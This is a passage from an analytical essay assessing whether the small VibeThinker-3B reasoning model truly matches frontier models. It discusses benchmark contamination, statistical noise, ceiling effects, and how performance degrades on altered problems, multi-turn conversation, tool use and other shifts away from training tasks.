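The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the two tests differ in more than contamination. Long arithmetic has little in common with competition mathematics, and the arithmetic test used a graded reward instead of the usual right-or-wrong one. Random rewards might fail on arithmetic because the model has no useful habit there for them to reinforce. With correct rewards, the model got better at problems it could not have memorised. That result is harder to dispute, and it counts against the broader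 sceptical claim because it means reinforcement learning does more than help a model recall answers.

### Whether VibeThinker-3B had seen its tests

Wu and colleagues studied models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and did not test VibeThinker-3B's base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The base model dates from 2024, so its pretraining can't have included the problems from the February 2026 AIME. Any leak of those problems must have come through Weibo's own training data.

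Such a leak was possible, because Weibo published its report in June 2026, four months after the exam. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, before the exam, so its 94.2% can't reflect memorised problems. A sceptic can therefore say that a leak may have raised Weibo's score in the tie but not DeepSeek's.

Xu and colleagues removed examples that shared word sequences with the test sets, a filter that catches copies but can miss paraphrases. For example, the question about 2²⁴ could be reworded as "Count the exponents above 1 for which 16,777,216 is a perfect power." The answer is still 7, but the two versions share hardly any wording. Weibo's pipeline rewrote existing problems on a large scale, so if its source material included a test problem, a rewritten version could have passed the filter.

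The scores show little sign of contamination. A model that depended on leaked problems should do worse on newer exams, which have had less time to spread online. VibeThinker-3B scores 91.4% on the 2025 AIME and 94.3% on the 2026 one. The earlier VibeThinker-1.5B scored about six points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but the drop for DeepSeek's R1 was almost ten points. Contamination may have added a little to VibeThinker-3B's scores, but it is unlikely to explain most of them.

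### Thirty problems

Measurement noise is a bigger problem for the claim of a tie. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed (the number that determines which tokens the software draws). On the small tests, the standard deviation across runs was 5 to 15 percentage points. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points, even when the researchers averaged over several seeds.

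Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. Dang and Ngo's Open-RS3, the model from the $42 training run, had scored 46.7% on the 2024 AIME. Over ten runs, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, only a point above the model it started from. DeepScaleR's score fell from the published 43.1% to 37.0%, but it stayed about eight points ahead of the same starting model on both the 2024 and 2025 exams. The retests show that one run on 30 problems isn't enough to distinguish a real gain from luck, but they don't show that all gains from reinforcement learning on small models are illusory.

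Weibo's 64 attempts per problem remove most of the noise from random sampling but do nothing about the choice of problems. If the examiners had set 30 other problems of the same difficulty, the score would have been different. For a score *p* on *n* problems, the standard error from this source is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.943\times0.057}{30}}\approx0.042$$

or about four percentage points. The formula treats each problem as one that the model either always solves or never solves. If VibeThinker-3B always solves 27 of the problems and solves the other three 43% of the time, the average is the same and the error falls to about three points. In either case, the exam is compatible with a real tie with DeepSeek V3.2, and also with a real difference of several points in either direction.

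The same calculation weakens some of the results in VibeThinker-3B's favour. Its ten-point lead over Qwen3.5-4B on the 2026 AIME is about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. Both models were tested on the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison would be more precise, but Weibo's report gives only totals.

IMO-AnswerBench is a more precise test because it has 400 problems, set at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which reduces the standard error to about two points. VibeThinker-3B scores 76.4% and Qwen3.5-4B scores 48.7%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. DeepSeek V3.2 scores 78.3%, but its lead over VibeThinker-3B is smaller than the standard error of the difference. The match with DeepSeek in mathematics therefore doesn't depend on the AIME. However, IMO-AnswerBench has been public since November 2025, so these results are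 stronger evidence against the objection about noise than against the one about contamination.

### Scores near the ceiling

A test has a ceiling effect when strong models solve nearly all of it, so that even large differences in ability barely change the score. A simple model of testing shows how much a ceiling can hide. Suppose the chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between the model's ability *a* and the problem's difficulty *d*:

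$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Two models with abilities of 5 and 7 would score 95% and 99% on problems of difficulty 2, and 50% and 88% on problems of difficulty 5. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 4 points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one.

The comparison with Google's Gemini 3 Pro follows this pattern in programming. All scores are percentages from Weibo's report, which gives no AIME 2026 score for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro:

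| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 96.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | – | 91.7 |
| HMMT25 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 68.2 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 38.9 | 58.8 |

VibeThinker-3B scores slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the 2026 AIME, so the two models would look equal on that test alone. But VibeThinker-3B trails by 7 points on LiveCodeBench and by 20 on OJBench, where the problems are harder. A 20-point gap would be nearly three standard errors even if OJBench had only 100 problems.

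In mathematics the pattern is less clear. VibeThinker-3B has a small lead on the AIME and trails by about seven points on the harder IMO-AnswerBench, compared with 20 on OJBench. So the gap in hard programming doesn't prove that there is an equally large gap in mathematics that the AIME fails to measure. Contest programming may depend more on rarely used algorithms, or Weibo's training in mathematics may have worked better than its training in code.

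On OJBench, VibeThinker-3B equals Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in the first half of 2025, and it beats that model on every other test in the table for which both have scores. It also scores higher on OJBench than OpenAI's o3 (25.4%) and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (32.5%). The ceiling effect hides a real lead for the best models of late 2025, but it does not explain how a 3-billion-parameter model keeps up with the leading models of a few months earlier on hard contest problems.

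### Separate tests and newer rivals

The rivals' scores come from published reports and leaderboards, and as Raschka points out, the models were not all tested with the same software. They may have had different prompts, limits on answer length and rules for accepting an answer. For mathematics, Weibo used a language model as a judge alongside a program that checks answers. Using this judge could affect scores on IMO-AnswerBench, where answers can be complicated expressions, but hardly on the AIME, where every answer is an integer.

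These differences don't clearly favour any one model, because every developer, including Weibo's rivals, has a reason to report results under settings that suit its own model. The swings that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured also came mostly from weaker models, whose scores had more room to change. But a difference in settings could easily change a score by two or three points, as much as many of the gaps that Weibo presents as a match.

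Weibo's claim to "frontier-level performance" also rests on comparisons with older models, from late 2025 and early 2026. Its main comparison includes Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. By October 2026 the strongest models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that month that Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. School competitions such as the AIME can no longer measure how far a small model is behind the strongest ones, which now solve much harder problems.

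### The LeetCode contests

Weibo answers the charge of memorisation mainly with a test on recent contests from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The test covered eight contests of four problems each. VibeThinker-3B wrote four Python programs for each of the 32 problems, without seeing the results of earlier attempts, and 123 of the 128 programs passed (96.1%).

Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in Biweekly Contest 183, where it passed 12 of 16 attempts. Seven of the 13 rival models also scored 12 there. The most likely explanation is that all eight models failed the same hard problem on all four attempts. If so, VibeThinker-3B solved 31 of the 32 problems at least once.

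These problems didn't exist when Alibaba trained the base model, and Weibo published its report only 15 days after the last contest, so solutions had little time to enter the training data. A model that relied on recall should have done much worse here. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for instance, could recite more than half of MATH-500 but none of LiveMathBench. VibeThinker-3B must have worked out most of these programs, no doubt using standard techniques it had practised on similar problems, as human contestants do.

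The ranking of the models deserves less confidence. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the sample is closer to 32 than to 128. The standard error on VibeThinker-3B's score is then about 3.4 points, which puts it level with GPT-5.2, at 95.3%. The contests also have a ceiling, since OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 127. Some of the other results are hard to square with harder programming tests, as these percentages show:

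| Model | LeetCode contests | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 96.1 | 80.2 | 38.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 54.7 |
| GLM-5 | 76.6 | 85.5 | 55.0 |

GLM-5 leads VibeThinker-3B by 16 points on OJBench but trails it by almost 20 on LeetCode. A difference in settings, such as how long each model could reason before answering, might explain the reversal. Xu and colleagues left out one contest because LeetCode's public ranking of language models had no results for it, which suggests that the rivals' figures came from that ranking rather than from Weibo's own tests.

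The contests also provide little evidence about transfer to other kinds of work, since they closely resemble the programming problems in Weibo's training. They never require a model to find a fault in a large existing program, ask what a vague request means, or even write in a language other than Python. VibeThinker-3B's results on altered problems and its users' complaints are separate evidence.

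### A test with rules fixed in advance

Each of Weibo's tests addresses only part of the sceptics' case. The 2026 AIME is recent, but it has few problems and scores on it are close to the maximum. The LeetCode contests have the same weaknesses. IMO-AnswerBench is large and fairly hard, but it was public for months before Weibo finished its work. All of the VibeThinker-3B scores also come from Weibo, its developer. A convincing test would use many hard, unpublished problems, and someone other than Weibo would run it.

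MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, is well suited to checking whether tests overstate the match between small and large models. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams such as the 2024 AIME are now so widely available online that a high score no longer shows whether a model reasoned or remembered the answers. The paper also objects that the usual tests ignore proofs, which matters for a model like VibeThinker-3B, whose training in mathematics mainly checked final answers. According to Stanford AIMS's *MathArena* page, the collection has 1,734 problems, including some that require written proofs, which judges mark criterion by criterion. It also includes the models' results on individual problems, so researchers can compare two models on the same questions.

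*VibeThinker 3B LQ8 GGUF*, a page for an unofficial compressed version of VibeThinker-3B, reproduces the original model's instructions, which recommend AMOBench for comparing it with leading models. The instructions describe AMOBench as harder than the International Mathematical Olympiad and suggest allowing 60,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer. AMOBench's standard answers are public, however, so it would be more useful as a guide to how hard the test problems should be than as a source of them.

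Pre-registration means publishing the rules of a test before running it, so that nobody can choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. The organisers would name the exact versions of the models, the prompts, the token limits and the marking rules. They would also have to say in advance how small a gap counts as a match. Suppose they choose five points, and two equally good models turn out to disagree on 20% of the problems, with one right and the other wrong. To estimate the gap to within five points with 95% confidence, they would need

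$$n=0.20\times\left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 307$$

problems. That is ten times as many as one year's AIME, so the organisers would have to combine several contests or commission new problems. They should aim for a difficulty at which the best model solves perhaps two-thirds, which leaves room for a gap to appear.

VibeThinker-3B is convenient for such a test because its parameters are public and fixed. It can't have trained on any contest held after its release in June 2026, including the 2027 AIME. Its rivals may receive updates, so the organisers should run every model as soon as the problems appear. The test should include DeepSeek V3.2, to check Weibo's original claim, and the leading models at the time, to measure the current gap.

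If the match is real, VibeThinker-3B should stay within five points of DeepSeek V3.2 on the new mathematics problems, as it does on IMO-AnswerBench. If leaked problems produced the match, VibeThinker-3B should fall well behind on all the new problems, including the easy ones. If the ceiling on test scores produced it, the two models' scores should be close on the easy problems and further apart on the hard ones. To test for this, the organisers should sort the problems by difficulty before any model attempts them.

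## How performance changes as inputs move away from the training tasks

New contest problems, however hard, resemble the training tasks, so VibeThinker-3B could match DeepSeek V3.2 on hundreds of them and still do badly when a user leaves out a condition, asks a follow-up question or wants something looked up. Specialised models tend to lose accuracy as inputs move away from what their training rewarded. General-purpose models do too, however, and a few small models have held up better than sceptics would expect.

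### Altered and recombined problems

After a small change to a problem, the usual method may still work or may fail. For example, the smallest value of x² − 6x + 10 is 1, because the expression equals (x − 3)² + 1. The same method works if the numbers in the expression change, but not if x must be at least 5, because x can then no longer be 3 and the answer becomes 5. A model that recognises the type of problem but ignores the condition will still answer 1.

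In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of change to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. When the original method no longer worked, OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. The models sometimes applied that method without checking whether it still fitted. Some of the loss probably came from the new problems being harder. We can't tell from these two figures whether small models lose more, because neither company has published its model's size.

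*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of VibeThinker-3B because it used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models, then tested them at three distances from the training problems. If a model had practised counting the paths across small grids, the nearest test would use larger grids. A more distant test would combine path-counting with another practised skill, such as divisibility, and the most distant would require a new method because the practised one would be useless. Training clearly helped on the nearest problems, helped much less on the combined ones and did almost nothing for those that required a new method. Weibo's training was longer and more varied, so its effects may extend to more distant problems, but Weibo has not published a test of this sort.

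Arithmetic with longer numbers is a useful test because the difficulty can grow while the method stays the same. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36. If a model gets each product right 99% of the time and makes no other mistakes, it will get 91% of the short problems right and 70% of the long ones. At twelve digits it needs 144 products, and its accuracy falls to about 24%. We'd expect a gradual decline like this from a model that has learned the method but sometimes makes mistakes. If accuracy collapses just beyond the lengths used in training, the model probably never learned a general method.

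Accuracy can fall suddenly or gradually as inputs move away from the training tasks. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication problems of limited size. The model was almost always right on new problems of those sizes and almost always wrong on larger ones. GPT-3 is a very large model, so this collapse can't have come from a shortage of parameters. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on generated arithmetic and found that accuracy declined gradually as the number of steps grew.

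### Questions that have no answer

Training with a right-or-wrong check gives a model little reason to learn to point out when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. For example, if a user writes that a train leaves at noon for a city 240 kilometres away and asks when it will arrive, the right response is to point out that the speed is missing. But every training problem has an answer, so a reply that the problem can't be solved always earns zero, while a guess occasionally earns the full reward.

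Before fine-tuning VibeThinker-3B, Xu and colleagues at Weibo removed incomplete questions, and before reinforcement learning they removed problems that were never solved. Both steps make sense for teaching mathematics, but they make examples where the right response is to decline even rarer, so the model can have seen few such mathematics problems, if any.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with missing information, false premises or no known answer. Models with further training for reasoning were on average 24% worse at declining to answer than comparable models without it, even in mathematics and science. The models in that comparison had 32 and 70 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating other models' answers. The result is good evidence that training for reasoning can cause this problem, but it does not show whether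 the problem is worse in smaller models or whether reinforcement learning also causes it.

Weibo did not test VibeThinker-3B on unanswerable questions. Such a test would need to mix in answerable questions, because a model that declined every question would otherwise score 100%.

### Instructions about the form of an answer

A model can solve a problem but fail to keep its answer under 200 words when asked. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that adds instructions about length, wording or layout to mathematics problems, and tested 23 reasoning models on it. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, was the best at following instructions, yet it followed all of them on only about half the problems. Training on long chains of thought, whether by distillation or reinforcement learning, often made models worse at following instructions,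 and the decline was greatest when they wrote long answers.

VibeThinker-3B is the main counterexample among small models. The table gives the IFEval and IFBench scores that Xu and colleagues collected, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.4 | 52.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14B | 84.9 | 51.7 |
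| SmolLM3 | 3B | 71.2 | 27.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 7B | 59.7 | 31.6 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 7B | 44.0 | 31.3 |

VibeThinker-3B leads the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B by less than four points on IFEval but by 15 on IFBench. In Weibo's comparison, only MiniMax M2.7, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5, each with more than 200 billion parameters, score higher on IFBench. This result is strong evidence that specialisation does not always make a model worse at following unfamiliar instructions.

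Xu and colleagues do not list the types of instruction rewarded in Instruct RL, the final stage of training. Some of IFBench's types may have been among them, so we can't tell how far the result extends. Without scores from before this stage, we also can't tell whether it restored instruction-following ability that the model had lost or improved a model that already followed instructions well.

Most IFEval prompts ask for a short piece of writing, while MathIF requires a model to keep track of an instruction through a long calculation. VibeThinker-3B was trained both to do long calculations and to follow explicit instructions, but its published scores don't show how well it does both at once.

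### Several turns of conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete requests into pieces. A simulated user revealed one piece per turn, as people often do when they work out what they want along the way. Across 15 models and six tasks, the average score fell by 39% compared with giving the whole request at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models did nearly as well as on the original request, so most of the loss must have come from spreading the information over several turns.

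The researchers ran each conversation repeatedly and measured both a model's scores in its good runs and the gap between its good and bad runs. Scores in the good runs fell by 16%, while the gap more than doubled. The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less reliably. They often answered before they had enough information, then built on the mistaken answer instead of starting again.

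These losses affected both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the leading commercial models of early 2025, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. Doing badly over several turns would therefore not by itself make VibeThinker-3B unusual. Specialisation would explain only the loss beyond what a general-purpose model of the same size suffers.

Such an extra loss is plausible because in the usual kind of verifiable training, the model reads one problem, writes one answer and gets one reward, so it never has to revise an answer when new information arrives. But this remains a guess, because Weibo's fine-tuning data included general conversation and all the tests in its report use single requests.

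### What users of VibeThinker-3B reported

Two days after the VibeThinker-3B report appeared, Nuñez (2026) covered the resulting argument about benchmarks for VentureBeat in *Why Weibo’s tiny VibeThinker-3B has the AI world arguing over benchmarks again*. Some early users said the model kept answering their first question after they had asked another, and others said it did not know a common Python tool. These anecdotes can't show how often the failures occur or whether another model of the same size would have done better.

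The repeated answers in the complaint may also have a cause outside the model. During a conversation, software uses a pattern called a chat template to join the earlier messages into one text. Akias reported in *tokenizer_config.json中的聊天模板似乎不正确* (roughly, "the chat template seems to be wrong") that with the template Weibo supplied, the model's thinking appeared in the body of its answer. WeiboAI confirmed that some programs for running models locally display the thinking this way, and said it had not yet fully checked every template.

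If the software keeps the model's reasoning about the first question in the conversation, a short second question may follow 20,000 tokens of it. The model could then easily return to the first problem. It is unknown whether this happened to the users who complained, but a tester could find out by running the same conversations with and without the old reasoning.

Other reports are more favourable. One user gave a 1.9-gigabyte compressed copy of the model a puzzle that small models often get wrong. Someone puts a strawberry in a cup, turns the cup upside down on a table, then lifts the cup and puts it in a microwave. The model correctly answered that the strawberry was still on the table. Another user pointed out that the model might have learned this puzzle, and suggested a version where a saucer is placed under the cup and both are moved together, so the strawberry ends up in the microwave.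 This is the same kind of alteration as in *MATH-Perturb*, and correct answers to both versions would be much stronger evidence of reasoning than a correct answer to the first alone.

The closest thing to a systematic outside test is a user's post, *some benchmark results for ZebraLogic*. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house and what each person drinks. The user ran all 80 of the three-by-three and four-by-four puzzles with Weibo's recommended settings and a limit of 40,000 tokens. The model averaged about 7,000 tokens per puzzle. A four-by-four puzzle has 24⁴, or 331,776, possible arrangements, so solving one takes deduction. But it still has a single answer that a program can check, and the clues supply all the information needed. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence of how well the model handles conversation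 or missing information.

In a post called *I Apologize on Behalf of Humanity*, another user defended Weibo against complaints from people who had used the model for things Weibo never designed it to do. The defence is fair as far as Weibo's claims go, since Weibo recommends the model only for problems with checkable answers. But it doesn't show how the model behaves on other problems, which matters to anyone who might use it more widely because of its scores.

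### Tool use

Weibo did not train VibeThinker-3B on tool calls or agent-style programming and advises against using it for either. In the model card, as copied on Hugging Face, Weibo also advises against using the model to coordinate requests to other software, and for programming it recommends contest problems like LeetCode's. WeiboAI has told users that the current release does not officially support tool calls.

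To call a tool, a model has to decide that it needs one, write the request in an exact format, read the result and continue. Solving contest problems involves none of these steps. The warning is good evidence that VibeThinker-3B is unsuitable for tool calling, but it doesn't show that small models can't learn it.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When the model writes a query, the software pauses it, adds the five best-matching passages to its text and lets it continue. The model can take up to ten turns and 8,192 tokens before it answers. All the training questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require two to four linked facts. For example, to find out where a film's director was born, the model must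 first find out who directed the film.

They then tested the model on seven question sets, six of which had played no part in training. The average share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 9.2% to 35.2% in the best run, which cost between $120 and $140 to train at full length. These are that run's scores on each set:

| Question set | Exactly right, % |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.1 |
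| Bamboogle | 39.2 |
| PopQA | 37.0 |
| Natural Questions | 36.3 |
| HotpotQA | 35.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.5 |
| MuSiQue (used in training) | 16.1 |

The model scored lowest on MuSiQue, the set it had trained on, because that set has the hardest questions. Its large average gain on sets it had not seen is more informative, since memorised training answers can't explain it. Jayadas and colleagues selected each run's best checkpoint using the same tests on which they report its score, which inflates the results somewhat but is very unlikely to account for a 26-point gain.

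However, much of the improvement may have come from the model learning to finish its answers. At the start of training, between 72% and 75% of attempts ended without a valid answer, mostly because the model ran out of tokens. In the best run, this fell to 1%, while the share of training attempts that were exactly right rose from under 5% to a peak of about 22%. By a rough calculation, about 17% of the attempts that gave an answer were right at the start, and 22% at the peak. The questions the model could finish at the start were probably easier, so its answers may have improved more than this, but finishing more often still seems to have contributed more to the gain than better answers did.

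The form of the reward also affected this. Jayadas and colleagues compared an exact-match reward with two rewards that gave partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer were "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" would earn two-thirds of a point under partial credit and nothing under exact match. When 5% of attempts succeed, a group of five contains no success about 77% of the time, and a model trained using GRPO with the exact-match reward learns nothing from such a group. After up to 180 steps, the exact-match runs averaged 27.1%, while the partial-credit runs averaged 30.5% and 30.7%. On questions requiring several facts, the exact-match models failed to finish 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the partial-credit models. One exact-match run improved late in training, so the gap might narrow with more steps.

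The starting model was also very sensitive to prompt wording. Before training, Jayadas and colleagues replaced a wordy prompt with a minimal one, which multiplied the model's score by 6.6. Searching through 12 variants then multiplied it by roughly another 1.7. Together these changes raised the score about elevenfold, while the best training run raised it less than fourfold. Training and testing used the same prompt, so the results show that the model could handle new questions, but not that it would do as well with differently worded instructions.

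The shift is moderate compared with others in this section, because every test question has a short factual answer and the model uses the same search tool throughout. A 0.8-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to use one tool and apply it to unfamiliar questions. Using a tool it has never seen would be a much larger shift.

Access to the right encyclopedia did not always make up for what the small model didn't know. In the failed attempts that Jayadas and colleagues inspected, the most common remaining problem was failing to identify the person or thing that linked one fact to the next. They did not count these failures or compare them with a larger model's, so it is unclear how many more parameters would help.

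### A guarantee for a specialised model

A test score estimates how well a model will do on similar inputs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) instead derives a minimum accuracy that holds with a stated probability. It does this for versions of Qwen3.5-4B specialised in mathematics, programming, general knowledge or Text-to-SQL (turning a question into a database query).

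The idea behind the guarantee is that a simple change to a model is unlikely to fit a large training set by luck. If *C* bits are enough to describe the change, there are at most 2^C changes it could have been. The fewer the possibilities, the less likely it is that one of them does well on the training problems but badly on others like them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy *R* satisfies

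$$R\ \ge\ \hat R-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}}-\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(3/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the accuracy measured on $m_0$ of the training problems, with *n* answers to each, and *m* is the total number of training problems. The first square root accounts for testing only some of the problems. The second accounts for having chosen the change to suit the training data, and it grows with *C*.

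The mathematics training set had 456,285 problems, and Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 of them, with 64 answers each. The change took 7,726 bits to describe. With δ at 0.05, the first penalty is 2.2 percentage points and the second is 8.6. A measured accuracy of 60% would therefore guarantee about 49%.

To compress the change to 7,726 bits, Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, using the TinyLoRA method of Morris and colleagues. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values. The students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' performance, and their updates took on average 14,796 times fewer bits than the teachers' updates. Without that compression, the penalty in mathematics would exceed 1,000 percentage points, so the formula would guarantee nothing.

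Across the four fields, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the starting model's measured accuracy, so the students had learned something that applied beyond their training problems. As in the search study, part of what they learned may have been the answer format. The starting model got only about 5% right on Text-to-SQL, under rules that cut off any answer after 4,096 tokens and required the query to appear between particular tags.

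The proof treats the training problems as a random sample of the problems the model will later receive, so the guarantee holds only for inputs like the training set. No amount of compression extends it to other inputs. Suppose a model has a guaranteed accuracy of 60% on problems like its training set, but 30% of its users' questions are of another kind. It might fail every one of those, so the guaranteed accuracy across all questions drops to 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. If the other 70% also differ from the training problems, there is no guarantee.

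Zhu and colleagues offer a second bound for new kinds of input, but it requires a set of such inputs with known answers. With 4,096 of them and 64 attempts at each, the bound is the measured accuracy minus about 2.4 points. This is essentially an ordinary test with an allowance for chance. A developer can use it to check a shift that someone has already identified and collected examples of, but not one that nobody anticipated.

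They used this bound to test each student on the other three fields, and the results suggest that narrow training doesn't leave a model useless elsewhere. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the starting model's measured accuracy. The student trained on mathematics improved in all three other fields, by almost 26 points in general knowledge. The worst result was for the Text-to-SQL student on mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4 points below the starting model's measured accuracy. That doesn't prove a loss, because the guaranteed accuracy is by design lower than the student's measured accuracy. All four fields have checkable answers, though, so the tests don't cover open-ended conversation.

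### One graded series for three models

The studies above used different models, tasks and scoring rules, so the drops in performance they report can't be compared directly. No study described here compares a specialised small model with both its base model and a generalist of the same size over the same series of shifts. Without that comparison, a large drop in the specialised model's score could be due to specialisation, small size or a harder test.

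Such a series could begin with a few hundred new mathematics problems and present each one in several forms. Finding the smallest value of x² − 6x + 10 would lead to versions like these:

- The problem adds the condition that x must be at least 5.
- The final 10 becomes an unspecified constant, and the problem still asks for a number.
- The user asks for the original answer in one sentence with no digits.
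- The expression comes in the first message, and the condition on x in the second.
- The expression is in a file that the model has to open.

The mathematics hardly changes between versions, so a lower score would mostly reflect the change in presentation. Each model should attempt every version many times, because Laban and colleagues found that a model's reliability can fall much more than its best performance.

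VibeThinker-3B would be the specialised model and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B its base. The base model would need a few worked examples in its prompt because it hasn't learned to answer questions in a conversation. The generalist would ideally be another copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, trained for just as long on a broad mixture of tasks. Qwen3.5-4B is available and close in size, but its pretraining was different.

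If $S_0$ is a model's score on the original problems and $S_d$ its score on altered version *d*, the extra loss from specialisation is

$$E_d=\big(S_0^{\text{spec}}-S_d^{\text{spec}}\big)-\big(S_0^{\text{gen}}-S_d^{\text{gen}}\big)$$

Suppose that changing a task lowers the specialised model's accuracy from 90% to 50% and the generalist's from 60% to 45%. The specialised model is more brittle, because it loses 25 points more than the generalist, but it is still five points more accurate on the changed task. A user who needed that kind of answer would still be better off with it.

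The base model's score on the same version would show whether specialised training helped or hurt performance there. If the base model scored 20%, training would have helped, though by less than on the original problems. If it scored 65%, training would have made the model worse at something it could already do.

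## Whether rewards, imitation or small size cause the weakness

A specialised model might do badly off-task because its training rewarded only a few kinds of answer, because it learned by imitating another model, or because it has few parameters. VibeThinker-3B's scores can't separate these causes, because the model is small and Weibo trained it first on other models' solutions and then mainly on problems with checkable answers. Experiments that vary one condition at a time suggest that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. Narrow rewards seem mostly to leave some abilities undeveloped. The few comparisons across model sizes give little sign that small models forget more than large ones.

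### Forgetting and never having learned

Forgetting means losing an ability the model demonstrably had before. Nobody had trained VibeThinker-3B's base model to hold a conversation, so if VibeThinker-3B converses badly, it may never have learned to converse well. Any conversational skill it has probably comes largely from the general chat and open-ended requests in Weibo's own training.

A base model may have almost no conversational ability to lose. Yin and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges replies to ordinary requests against those of a reference model. The base model won 4.3% of the comparisons, after a correction for length. But a base model can already do well on other tests. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 69.2% on IFEval in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), so a large fall on that test after further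 training would count as forgetting.

Weibo could check whether its own model never learned to converse or learned and then forgot. Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint from each stage of reasoning training and could give them all the same conversation test. A score that was low throughout would mean the model never learned, while one that was high after fine-tuning and fell during the mathematics stage would mean it forgot.

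### Learning from another model's answers

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model rigid even on the task it was trained on. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, to play a card game in which the player combines four cards, using each once, into an expression equal to 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, the training rule allows 10 + 8 + 4 + 2, but the new rule requires a different expression, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4.

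A second task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model practised with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to answer with "left" and "right". The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, in percent:

| Task | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
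| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fine-tuned model probably kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for, which would explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning avoided this, although its gains in the card game were small. The method also depended on some initial fine-tuning to teach the model to answer in a consistent format. These tests measure how well a model adapts a practised skill to a new rule, not whether it loses unrelated abilities.

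Huan and colleagues measured that directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. One copy imitated correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, a larger model, and another learned by GRPO with a check on the final answer. All scores are percentages:

| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
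| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
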